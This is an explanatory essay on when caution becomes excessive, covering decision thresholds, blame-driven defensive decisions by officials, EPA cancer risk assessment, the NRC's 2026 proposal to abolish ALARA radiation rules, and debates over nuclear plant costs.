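# When caution costs too much: nuclear safety, drug approval, defensive medicine and AI agents

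## What makes caution excessive, and why decision-makers choose it

Caution is excessive when the last increment of it leaves the people affected worse off than they would be without it. The problem arises wherever one party decides whether another may do something that might cause harm. A drug regulator decides whether a company may sell a medicine. A nuclear regulator decides how far a plant must cut radiation doses that are already below the legal limit, and a doctor decides whether a patient can go home without another scan. Developers of AI systems now make a similar choice when they decide which requests a system should refuse and when it should stop and ask before acting. In most of these cases, the person who sets the level of caution does not bear the losses it causes. Much of the argument over the older cases is therefore about whether the caution protected the public or mainly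 the official or doctor who ordered it.

### Two errors and the line between them

Anyone who screens for danger can make two kinds of error. A wrongly blocked action is one they stop or refuse even though it would have done more good than harm, as when a bank declines a traveller's own card at a hotel desk and leaves her with nowhere to sleep. A wrongly allowed action is one they let through even though it did, or was likely to do, more harm than good, as when the bank approves a payment for a thief. With the same information about each payment, the bank can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

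Where it should draw the line depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the loss if the bank allows a harmful one, and B the benefit lost if it blocks a harmless one. Allowing the action carries an expected loss of p × H. Blocking it carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. The bank should block when

p × H > (1 − p) × B,

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + H).

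The right-hand side is the threshold. The formula assumes that a correct decision causes no loss, and it needs both losses in the same unit, which is often the hard part when one loss is money and the other is years of life.

Computer scientists use this rule to set automatic classifiers, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits its explanation to Elkan. Medicine's version is the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* explains that a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. That point varies widely with the stakes. Doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, an example from *Piloting a new method to estimate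 action thresholds in medicine*.

Suppose allowing a harmful case loses 1,000 (H) and blocking a harmless one loses 10 (B). Blocking is then right when the chance of harm is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. Now take 1,000 cases that each carry a 2% chance of harm. About 20 are harmful and 980 harmless. Allowing them all loses 20,000 and blocking them all loses 9,800, so blocking is right even though 98% of the blocked cases are harmless. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, makes the same point about the body's defences, such as pain, cough and anxiety. When a response does little harm and a missed danger does a lot, even the best possible system gives many false alarms. A large number of harmless blocked cases is therefore weak evidence of excessive caution, and the evidence has to come from cases near the threshold instead.

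If the decision-maker still feels all of H but only a tenth of B, because the rest of the lost benefit falls on strangers, their threshold for blocking drops to 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If 1,000 cases each have a 0.5% chance of harm, with 5 harmful and 995 harmless, blocking them all causes a total loss of 9,950, while allowing them causes a loss of 5,000. But the decision-maker feels a loss of only 995 from blocking and 5,000 from allowing, and so blocks them. Given the odds available at the time, the decision-maker wrongly blocks every case with a chance of harm between 0.1% and 1%.

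The threshold shifts when an official feels a larger share of one loss than of the other. Distance from the consequences is not enough by itself, since an official who felt a tenth of both losses would still draw the line at a 1% chance of harm. An official who felt all of B but only a tenth of H would be too lax, and would allow anything with less than about a 9% chance of harm.

### Who hears about each error

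Officials have reason to worry more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a good one. A patient injured by an approved drug can be identified and may hire a lawyer, and a journalist can trace the injury to the official who approved the drug. A patient who would have lived if the drug had arrived a year earlier usually can't be identified, and even the family may never learn that the delay mattered. Complaints, inquiries and lawsuits start from injuries that people can identify, so they tend to concern what officials wrongly allowed.

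The tendency has exceptions. In their 1986 paper on American health regulation, *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser observed that a single large accident draws more public concern than the same number of deaths spread out one or a few at a time. They added that cancers from pollution are usually so scattered that nobody can distinguish them from random variation. In such cases, the victims of a wrongly allowed pollutant cannot be identified either, so an official who responded only to complaints might well be too lenient.

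*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) formalises this intuition. A regulator must choose between being tough on an electricity company, by opening a review to cut its rates, and being generous, by doing nothing. The regulator should be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high, but sees only a noisy signal of those costs. Abler regulators get more accurate signals. Regulators know their own ability, but the outsiders whose opinion matters to them, such as professional peers and future employers, do not. The company knows its true costs and announces that it will publicise any mistaken tough decision, but it keeps quiet about mistaken generous ones.

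Able regulators follow their signals because scrutiny reveals their skill. Less able regulators know that their tough decisions will be exposed as wrong more often than outsiders expect. If they care enough about their reputation, they sometimes make a generous decision when their signal favors a tough one. They don't always do this, because then any tough decision would mark a regulator as able, and they would want to make some tough decisions themselves. The result is too many generous decisions, even though no regulator in the model takes bribes and all of them would like to do a good job. The bias disappears if the company exposes both kinds of mistake, or neither.

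Leaver tested the idea on 99 electric utilities in 39 American states between 1982 and 1990. She reasoned that commissioners with short terms must think sooner about their next job, so they should care more about their reputations. Longer terms were associated with more rate reviews when a utility's costs had been falling. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average, and an extra year was associated with household bills about $20 a year lower. If companies were instead buying off regulators who stayed long enough to be worth influencing, longer terms should have led to fewer reviews.

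The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The records do not always show whether the company or the commission asked for a review, and Leaver concedes that long-serving commissioners may simply have learned the job. Her best reply is that reviews dropped as soon as states shortened terms, before the commissioners in office could have lost any experience.

The regulators in her study erred towards leniency, which counts against the view that officials are cautious by nature. They favoured whoever could embarrass them. If the model is reversed, so that the interest group exposes generous mistakes but not tough ones, the regulators err towards toughness instead. Fear of complaints produces excessive caution only where the people hurt by a wrongly allowed action can complain more effectively than those hurt by a wrongly blocked one.

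Managers readily admit to this kind of self-protection. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed a large German public administration with about 20,000 managers. Managers passed the invitation down through six levels, and the researchers estimate that between 1,500 and 2,700 received it. Of those, 950 answered. The main question asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a "defensive" component, meaning that they had passed over the best option for the organisation to protect themselves. The average was 2.5. About 80% reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half were defensive.

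Artinger and colleagues consider these figures conservative because people tend to underreport such behaviour. They may be right, but the question began by saying that defensive decisions are frequent in organisations, which could have raised the answers. The figures also depend on managers' own judgement of what was best.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions where their teams treated failure as something to learn from rather than looking for someone to blame (a correlation of −0.31). Of the examples they gave, 35% involved avoiding conflict and 19% involved giving way to superiors. Unlike most physicians, most managers did not see legal consequences as an important driver. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with 315 managers that provides some evidence that team culture affects these decisions. In invented scenarios, managers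 decided more defensively when they faced both a team in which it felt unsafe to speak up and a leader who lacked authenticity.

### Excess without self-protection, and the reverse

Self-protective caution is caution that someone chooses because it shields them from blame, lawsuits or punishment. It isn't always excessive. A pharmacist who checks every dose twice only out of fear of a lawsuit may be doing what patients would want. Self-protection can also lead people to take risks. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who bought assets they thought were overvalued because everyone else was buying.

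Caution can also become excessive when people have nothing to hide. Nichols and Zeckhauser described this in cancer risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To estimate the danger of a chemical, the agency's scientists had to judge how much of it factories emitted, how much people took in and how many cancers each unit of exposure caused. They tended to fill gaps in the evidence at each step with cautious assumptions. They might assume that plants ran at full capacity, or that someone spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. They counted benign tumours in laboratory animals along with malignant ones, and took their data from the most sensitive strain.

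Each assumption looks prudent on its own, but the factors multiply. If a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts considered only two values for each of three factors, and their highest estimate was still 35,000 times their lowest. Standard practice would have been to use the highest.

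Caution is excessive here because the estimate of p is too high, even though the threshold is correct. An official with no selfish motive who applies the correct 1% threshold to risk estimates that are 32 times too high will block everything with a true risk above about 0.03%. In the worked example, this error is worse than ignoring nine tenths of the benefit.

Inflated estimates can also put risks in the wrong order, because some risks are inflated more than others. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but assessors overstate A twofold and B tenfold. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are substitutes, a regulator who bans B pushes people towards A, the more dangerous one. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought conservative estimates might well raise total risk in this way, though they called the question open.

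Caution can also build up over time through a ratchet, in which officials tighten requirements after each alarm and seldom loosen them. Unequal blame is enough to cause this, since whoever loosens a rule will be blamed for the next accident, while the cases the rule wrongly blocks raise no alarm. But officials do sometimes loosen requirements, so the claim that a ratchet exists needs historical evidence. *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, published in Resources, examined the EPA shortly after the agency decided, in September 1988, to rewrite its guidelines. Every chemical re-evaluation proposed by then had lowered the estimated risk, generally about tenfold, including those for arsenic and dioxin.

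### The case for wide margins

The best defence of a wide margin is that decision-makers can only guess at p and H, and some losses cannot be undone. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that when an automated system's estimates of p are overconfident, a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees its error rates. Uncertainty about H can matter more. Suppose that in the earlier example a harmful case causes a loss of 1,000 nine times in ten and 100,000 the tenth time. The average loss is now 10,900, and the correct threshold falls from about 1% to about 0.09%, which is almost the same threshold used by the official who ignored nine tenths of the benefit.

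The risk of irreversible harm is another reason to choose caution. An official can reconsider a refusal when better evidence arrives, but cannot undo a catastrophe. Sometimes there is also no scientific basis for choosing among alternative assumptions. A committee of the National Academies considered that situation in 1983 and declined to recommend a general rule, but it noted that the most conservative assumption may be appropriate.

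Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted policy makers to use the average of the plausible risk estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. Suppose one chemical gives a person a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer each year, and another is probably harmless but has a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second chemical's average risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of the first, but many people would avoid it because its worst-case risk is ten times as high. Aversion to risk does not change which chemical is the better choice, because with either one the person gets cancer or does not.

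That reply seems right about uncertainty in p, since a single decision with an equal chance that p is 0.1% or 1.9% is equivalent to one where p is 1%. It is less effective against the rest of the defence, because a small chance of an enormous H raises the average itself, and a one-off average leaves out the value of waiting to learn more. Someone also has to supply the weights for the average, and the two economists accepted that for several steps in cancer assessment these could only be experts' subjective guesses. So a wide margin is easiest to justify where the worst loss is far larger than the usual one and waiting does little harm. It is harder to justify where people die waiting, because blocking then does irreversible harm too.

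### Telling the motives apart

A threshold of 0.1% may thus reflect an honest allowance for disaster or an official's indifference to other people's losses, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Asking the official helps little, since either kind will talk about safety. A better test is to look for a case where the decision-maker's exposure to blame, lawsuits or punishment changes while the risk to everyone else stays the same. If the caution changes with the exposure, at least the part that changed was self-protective. Otherwise, the explanation is probably something else, such as sincere belief or compounded estimates. Military hospitals allow this kind of comparison because some of their patients can sue and others cannot.

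The Los Angeles police are another example. After the Rampart corruption scandal, formal oversight of officers rose in 1998, with public complaints as a basis for investigating them, and fell again in late 2002. Officers risk a complaint when they make an arrest, but rarely when they drive past. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021), named after the officers' own term for driving past, found that arrests per crime fell by 40% when accountability to the public rose and returned to their old level when it fell. The drop was almost 50% for narcotics and prostitution, where there is usually no victim to complain if officers don't make an arrest. The neighbouring Sheriff's Department showed no such swing, even at stations surrounded by areas that the city force patrolled, so a general change in crime is an unlikely explanation.

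The result is strong evidence that the officers were protecting themselves. Whether their caution was also excessive depends on how much good the missing arrests would have done, and after a corruption scandal, some of those arrests surely should not have been made. ProMarket's account of the research reports that homicides rose as the police withdrew, so at least part of the withdrawal probably harmed residents.

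## How the "as low as reasonably achievable" rule works in radiation protection

American nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories that work with radioactive material must keep people's radiation doses below a legal limit. For about fifty years they have also had to reduce doses further wherever they reasonably can, a duty known as ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, enforces both requirements. In July 2026 it proposed abolishing ALARA.

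The limits are 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem a year for a member of the public. A rem is a unit of dose adjusted for how much harm each kind of radiation does. The average American already receives about 0.62 rem a year from natural sources and man-made ones such as medical X-rays, according to *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), a submission from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff.

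### Why a legal limit is not a stopping point

The duty to go below the limit comes from the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. As a formula,

extra risk of fatal cancer = k × dose,

where k is about 0.0005 per rem, a figure the NRC uses in its 2026 proposal. A worker who receives the full 5 rem in a year takes on an extra risk of about 1 in 400. At 2.5 rem the risk is 1 in 800, and at 0.05 rem it is 1 in 40,000.

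The formula works the same way above and below 5 rem. When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it set the limit so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries. A worker who receives 4.9 rem is within the law but still runs that risk. If hanging a lead blanket over a pipe would halve the risk, the plant would have no good reason to refuse.

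Skin burns are different because they appear only above a known dose. A regulator can set the limit a little below that dose, since lowering it further would not prevent any more burns.

Under LNT, halving a dose of 0.1 rem prevents only a fiftieth as much harm as halving a dose of 5 rem, so LNT does not imply that a plant should cut every dose as far as it can. Small doses justify correspondingly little spending, and the word "reasonably" in ALARA allows for this.

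In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the independent body whose advice most national rules follow, recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", a stricter wording than today's. American regulators put the principle into their rules at the start of the 1970s; Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) dates this to 1971. By the middle of the decade they had replaced "practicable" with "reasonably achievable". Engineers can decide what is practicable, but someone has to weigh the dose avoided against the cost of avoiding it to decide what is reasonable. The ICRP now calls this weighing "optimization". In 1977 it warned that the true risk at low doses might be lower than implied by the deliberately cautious assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose.

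### The price of a person-rem

The NRC has long had a dollar figure for that weighing. Because LNT makes risk proportional to dose, the NRC can add up a group's doses and price the total, which is measured in person-rem. Ten people who each receive 1 rem have a total dose of 10 person-rem, and so do a hundred people who each receive 0.1 rem. LNT predicts the same number of radiation-caused cancers in both groups.

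The NRC sets the price per person-rem by multiplying the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, by the risk of fatal cancer per rem. It used $1,000 from 1975 and $2,000 from 1995, and its present figure is $5,200, in 2014 dollars. At a risk of 0.0005 per rem, the present figure implies a little over $10 million for each death prevented.

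Suppose 20 maintenance workers each receive 0.2 rem a year from the same pipe, or 4 person-rem in all. A shield that removed three quarters of that dose and lasted ten years would save 30 person-rem, worth $156,000 at $5,200 per person-rem. The shield would pass the test if it cost $80,000 but fail if it cost $300,000, or $10,000 per person-rem saved. At the older value of $2,000 per person-rem, even the $80,000 shield would have failed.

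Suppose the engineer then proposes a second layer, also for $80,000, that would save another 5 person-rem. At $16,000 per person-rem, this layer fails the cost test by a wide margin. But if the engineer submits both layers as one project, it costs $160,000 and saves 35 person-rem, or about $4,600 per person-rem, and it passes. A cost test therefore stops excessive caution only if someone applies it to each addition separately.

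### How practice can go past the price

The NRC concedes in its proposal that the $5,200 figure has not worked as a ceiling. It reports that plants vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a dose, and that their in-house figures are generally well above its own. It says that a test of reasonableness gradually became an expectation that a plant should use any available means of reducing dose.

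This could happen without anyone at the NRC asking for it. "Reasonable" has no fixed meaning, and the health physicist Emily Caffrey told Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that people disagree about what it covers. A plant manager who turns down a shield may have to defend that judgement to an inspector, and the NRC can take enforcement action, but a manager who buys an unnecessary shield faces no such inquiry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also compares plants by collective dose, which gives a manager near the bottom of the list a reason to spend more whatever the price per person-rem. As other plants reduce their doses, a plant has to reduce its own further to keep its rank.

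If plants do overspend in this way, they do so even if LNT is right, because the $5,200 figure already assumes that it is. A plant that pays $20,000 to avert a person-rem spends about $40 million for each death it would prevent under LNT. For someone who thinks LNT has an even chance of being right and that low doses are otherwise harmless, the correct price would be $2,600.

It is unclear how large the overspending is. The Environmental Protection Network objects that the NRC put no evidence of such cases on the record. In 2021 the NRC itself refused petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that a plant complies by taking reasonable measures and does not have to reach an absolute minimum. It still considers that description of the rule correct. It has changed only its view of how the rule works in practice, and did so after a president ordered it to look again. The new view has some support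 from people with less at stake. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University who criticises parts of the proposal, told Nuclear News that he approves of ALARA at its core but that it has been "consistently misinterpreted".

Plants may also have sensible reasons to pay more than $5,200, even where the health benefit alone would not justify it. Bahadori points out that workers who believe their risk has risen may demand higher pay, and that very low releases make it easy to rebut claims that a plant is harming its neighbours.

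The collective dose at an average American reactor has fallen by about nine tenths since the early 1980s, and average individual doses have also fallen. The NRC partly credits its ALARA rules for today's generally low doses. But plants also shortened their refuelling shutdowns and had fewer breakdowns to repair, and doses in the early 1980s were unusually high because of the refits that followed the Three Mile Island accident. The fall therefore doesn't show how much ALARA achieved, let alone whether avoiding the last few person-rem was worth the money.

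### What is known about low doses

High doses of radiation are known to cause cancer, but the effect of low doses is hard to detect statistically. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, so a group of 100,000 would have about 20,000 such deaths, and chance alone would commonly move that total up or down by 125 or so. If each person received 10 rem, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts 500 extra deaths, which would stand out. At 1 rem each, it predicts 50, which is well within the ordinary variation. To detect an effect of 1 rem even twice the size of the random variation, researchers would need more than 2.5 million people, and they would also have to rule out small differences in smoking or diet.

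This matches what the ICRP concluded from the survivors of the atomic bombings. In a passage that the NRC quotes, it found cancer deaths proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. It added that at a few rem and below, studies of populations generally cannot show whether there is any extra risk. Risk estimates for such doses are extrapolated from higher ones. Many scientists reduce the estimated risk per unit of dose at low doses to allow for the body's repair mechanisms, but the size of the reduction is a matter of judgement.

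Studies of nuclear workers cover doses closest to those at issue. The largest include the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) and the American Million Person Study. Nuclear News reports that the results so far support a linear association between some cancers and cumulative dose, even at low levels. The 2023 INWORKS results cover about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. The rate of death from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray (about 100 rem for this kind of radiation), with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. If the baseline risk of dying from solid cancer is 20%, that is very roughly an extra 0.1 percentage points per rem, or twice the k in the NRC's proposal.

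When the researchers looked only at workers with less than about 10 rem in total, the estimated slope roughly doubled but became less certain. That result is hard to reconcile with a threshold anywhere near 10 rem, but it doesn't rule out one at, say, half a rem, because the slope is an average across the whole range. The obvious weakness is that the researchers did not have smoking histories for most workers, though leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly.

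Some critics of LNT believe in hormesis, the idea that low doses are good for people. In 2015 they petitioned the NRC to double the worker limit to 10 rem and give the public the same limit. The NRC refused in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence and no authoritative scientific body that supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. Other critics argue only that cells repair DNA and adapt to radiation, so a straight line drawn from high doses may overstate the risk at low ones. The NRC accepts that this is possible, and that at very low doses the margin of error includes zero harm.

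Even so, the possibility of a threshold undermines ALARA less than it seems to. NRC staff reasoned in a 2012 paper that there could be a true threshold only if DNA repair were totally effective at low doses, or if a single track of radiation could do no damage. A 2020 review concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The legal limit for workers is 5 rem, so even someone who is sure that a threshold exists has a reason to reduce doses towards 1 rem, though not below it.

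### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to undertake a wholesale revision of its regulations. The order set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It described LNT as flawed and directed the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which a plant would not have to reduce exposure further.

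The Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, dropped ALARA in January 2026, before the NRC made its proposal (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*). In March, three people familiar with an internal NRC draft told E&E News that the draft would loosen some of the maximum dose limits (*NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard*). The NRC then postponed publication several times from the original date of 30 April, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

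The version the NRC published on 15 July is less radical than the order invited. The NRC kept LNT as the most appropriate model available and found no scientific basis for a dose below which cancer risk disappears. It therefore rejected a system based only on fixed limits. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* suggests that a rule that keeps LNT should be easier to defend in court, because the NRC had reached the same conclusion after its review of 2015 to 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since.

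The NRC proposes to replace the general duty to reduce doses with a "graded approach" that requires set actions at set doses. A plant would have to train workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and individually monitor those expected to receive more than 0.5 rem. Both requirements already exist. The NRC also plans to issue guidance that would let a plant decline further measures, such as more shielding or robots, if they cost more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. A plant could ignore projected doses to the public below 0.025 rem a year and apply the same cost test above that level.

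The monetary value assigned to avoiding a person-rem would remain in use if ALARA ended, and would probably matter more. A manager can cite it now but may still have to argue with an inspector about what is reasonable. Under the new guidance, the figure would be an accepted reason to stop reducing doses further.

The NRC's proposal would keep the headline figures for its dose limits but make the limits more flexible. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says in the agency's announcement, NRC (2026), that the limits "remain unchanged". According to Nuclear News, a worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year, without a special exemption, as long as the five-year average stayed below the limit. Plants could also apply for higher public limits case by case. The yearly constraint on the dose from radioactive releases would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem. The NRC estimates that 70 years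 at the new level would cause about 0.09 fatal cancers per 100 people, compared with 0.04 at the old one.

The worker limit was already loose by international standards. Since 1990 the ICRP has recommended an average of no more than 2 rem a year over five years. The NRC decided in 1991 not to follow that recommendation, and in 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to start work toward a lower limit. The United States has therefore relied more on ALARA to keep doses low than countries with the stricter limit have, and removing it leaves a wider gap between the doses workers usually receive and the doses the law allows.

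### Savings and objections

Nieh's main argument for the change is that nobody can tell when they have done enough. Texas Public Radio reports that he asked Federal News Network listeners to imagine a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule that drivers must go as slowly as reasonably achievable. Drivers would not know whether that meant 50, 45 or 25. The comparison leaves out the $5,200 figure, which inspectors and managers can use to judge how much is enough. It fits better if they have been ignoring that figure in practice, as the NRC believes.

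Yet the NRC expects the proposal to save very little. In its draft regulatory analysis, it estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.53 million a year, the NRC itself $704,000 and the state agencies that share its work $244,000. The Environmental Protection Network divides the industry's share among more than 17,000 licences and gets about $560 a year for each. Bahadori calls the savings "quite small" and thinks higher wages could cancel them out.

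At the NRC's own price, the total of about $10.5 million is worth roughly 2,000 person-rem, which under LNT means about one extra cancer death. If the new rule raised the collective dose of workers and the public by more than that each year, the harm would outweigh the rule's measured savings. The NRC has not estimated the increase. In its draft analysis, it lists additional exposure of workers and the public under benefits, and says the health effects are "of unknown magnitude" but expected to be minimal. The Environmental Protection Network calls this appalling, and its main point is hard to answer. An agency that accepts LNT has to count extra dose as a cost, and the NRC already has a price for it.

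Defenders of dropping ALARA can reply that the figure mostly covers existing licensees, who may keep their present programmes, and that the larger gains would come from new designs. Nieh expects little change at today's large reactors but thinks developers of smaller ones could move faster once they know what they have to do. The NRC says it could not quantify some of the benefits. But the Environmental Protection Network asks for an example of even one project that ALARA has delayed or forced into a redesign, and notes that safer reactors should meet the existing rules more easily. On this evidence, the savings from dropping ALARA are small for existing plants and unproven for new ones. The larger question of whether excessive caution has made plants expensive to build is separate.

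Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that without ALARA, companies would lose a reason to maintain the practices that have protected workers and the public. The NRC answers that the remaining rules and the industry's own habits will keep doses low. But this is in tension with its claim that fear of enforcement has driven plants to take wasteful precautions. If that fear was the main cause, plants should relax once it is gone, and doses should rise somewhat. If doses stay where they are, either the plants had other reasons for their caution or they have already paid for the equipment and see no point in removing it. The change would therefore be a fair test of how much of the caution was self-protective, provided that someone keeps publishing the doses.

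Other objections concern the method more than the aim. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, favours a graded approach. But she told Nuclear News that she does not see how the NRC can extend annual limits without considering a worker's lifetime dose. She would begin individual monitoring at 0.1 rem, and she fears that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. The Environmental Protection Network argues that the NRC could have corrected overzealous use of ALARA with clearer guidance and explicit stopping points, without removing it from the regulations. The NRC considered a clarification but concluded that it would not last.

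The former EPA officials also complain that, with about twenty NRC rules under revision at once, it is hard to comment on any one of them because the assumptions behind it are changing in the others. The Breakthrough Institute's *Why Modernization of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Radiation Protection Framework Requires Coordination* is more favourable and treats the revision as a legitimate opportunity to modernise, but it also calls for the NRC to coordinate the change with other federal law. The EPA has its own radiation standards, which the NRC cannot relax. The America First Policy Institute's *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits*, by contrast, asks the NRC to go further and re-examine LNT and the dose limits.

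The comment period closed on 31 August 2026, after Nieh (2026) refused Senator Patty Murray's request to extend it. An NRC schedule from the spring had listed 23 November as the date for the final rule, but by September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) was listing 17 February 2027. On 3 November the NRC published a final rule on licensing hearings, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* reports. It had issued no final radiation rule by late November, so ALARA still applied to the plants and hospitals it regulated.

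## How much of the cost of nuclear plants comes from excessive caution

American utilities completed several large reactors in the early 1970s for about $170 million each. Plants of the same size completed in 1983 cost $1.7 billion on average, although consumer prices had only slightly more than doubled. The physicist Bernard Cohen gives these figures in *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (1990) and blames much of the increase on regulators who kept tightening safety requirements. Jack Devanney, a critic of American nuclear regulation, blames ALARA in particular. If he is right, the NRC's estimate that its new rules would save industry less than $10 million a year leaves out nearly all of what ALARA has cost, because it doesn't count the plants that were never built.

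### Devanney's argument

Devanney, in *ALARA*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. ALARA sets no dose at which a plant may stop. The regulator therefore asks whether the plant can afford a further reduction, and ignores whether the reduction is worth its cost.
2. A plant can afford any requirement that leaves its electricity competitive with electricity from other sources.
3. So the regulator keeps adding requirements until nuclear power costs about as much as its competitors.
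4. When a competitor gets cheaper, the regulator does not withdraw the requirements.
5. Nuclear power then costs more than its competitors, and utilities stop ordering plants.

By his account, fossil fuel prices soared in the 1970s, and the cost of nuclear power rose in step with the cost of coal. Coal got cheaper again from 1980, but the rules stayed in place and new construction stopped. He adds that the process discourages invention, since a developer who finds a cheaper design can expect the regulator to use up the saving.

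Devanney thinks regulators behave this way because of what they get blamed for. In *Nuclear is Too Costly* he writes that a regulator sees no benefit from a plant's clean electricity but "owns any problems". When he and his colleagues asked a group of Indonesian nuclear regulators to weigh nuclear power against coal, one said that coal's problems were not his concern. Devanney also describes a case at a federal laboratory in Idaho, where a forklift dripped slightly radioactive water along a road. The laboratory dug up a half-mile strip and sent it away for burial. The contractor's new asphalt was more radioactive than the material it replaced, because it contained local slag that was naturally high in thorium.

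These stories are weak evidence that regulators are protecting themselves. An official whose only legal duty is safety would give the same answer as the Indonesian regulator, even if he never considered his career. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which a reactor core in Pennsylvania partly melted, doesn't settle the motive either. It made the NRC easier to blame, but it also gave the agency good reason to think meltdowns were more likely than it had believed.

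A more basic problem with the first premise is that the NRC's price for avoided dose dates from 1975, the year Devanney gives for the formal adoption of ALARA. Cohen's figures imply that, after inflation, a plant cost about $1.3 billion more in 1983 than in the early 1970s. Suppose ALARA caused the whole increase. A thousand workers who each received today's legal limit of 5 rem a year would together receive 200,000 person-rem over 40 years. Even if ALARA had spared them all of it, the plant would have paid about $6,600 per person-rem, when the official price was $1,000. If it had spared them a tenth, the plant would have paid about $66,000. Plants do overspend, as the NRC now concedes, but for ALARA to have caused the whole increase, they would have had to ignore the price almost completely.

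Devanney's dates don't fit his last two premises either. He says American orders dried up in 1975, and Cohen reports that utilities completed no plant ordered after 1974. Coal didn't begin to get cheaper until about five years later, so its falling price can't explain the drop in orders. Devanney also writes in *Where did the turnkey contracts go* that fixed-price contracts for reactors had become unworkable by 1968, because the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, was changing its rules after companies had signed. Frequent rule changes may well have damaged the industry, but they began before ALARA's forerunner entered the rules at the start of the 1970s.

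### Cohen's ratchet

Cohen's account is broader and draws on more data. In the early 1970s the public grew worried about reactor safety, and regulators responded with new requirements, which they issued faster after Three Mile Island. According to Cohen, regulators only tightened the rules, even when experience showed that an early rule had been stricter than necessary. Between the early and late 1970s, the new requirements increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27%, the piping by 50% and the electrical cable by 36%. The time from starting a project to breaking ground rose from 16 months in 1967 to 54 months in 1980.

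Extra materials explain only a small part of the increase in cost. A contractor's regular estimates for the Department of Energy show that material costs rose 7.7% a year between 1976 and 1988 and labour costs rose 18.7% a year, while general inflation was 5.7%. Over those twelve years, material costs grew to about 2.4 times their original level and labour costs to almost 8 times. Labour cost less than materials in 1976 but more than twice as much by 1988. About half of the labour cost was for professionals such as design engineers, supervisors and quality inspectors.

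Cohen concludes that ratcheting quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. The real cost of labour and materials roughly doubled between 1971 and 1980, and he estimates that longer construction doubled the total again through interest and rising prices. The second doubling is hard to attribute to regulators. By Cohen's figures, interest and price rises multiplied the basic cost by 1.45 for a plant begun in 1973 and by 3.2 for one begun in 1980. The later plant took four years longer to build, but inflation had also risen from 4% to 12%.

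His comparison of good and ordinary nuclear projects also makes it harder to attribute their high cost to regulation alone. In 1987 labour cost about $1,520 per kilowatt of capacity at the median nuclear project and $660 at the best ones, compared with $520 for a coal plant. Field supervision cost almost five times as much at the median project as at the best ones. All the nuclear projects had the same regulator and the same ALARA rule.

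Cohen attributes the gap to "regulatory turbulence", his term for rule changes that came when plants were half built and hit some projects harder than others. Bad management would produce the same gap, but Cohen replies that costs also soared at utilities with a good record. Commonwealth Edison, which serves Chicago, built reactors for $146 per kilowatt in 1970–71 and for $1,880 in 1985–87. This is good evidence that something changed for the whole industry, but it doesn't explain why some plants of the 1980s cost so much less than others.

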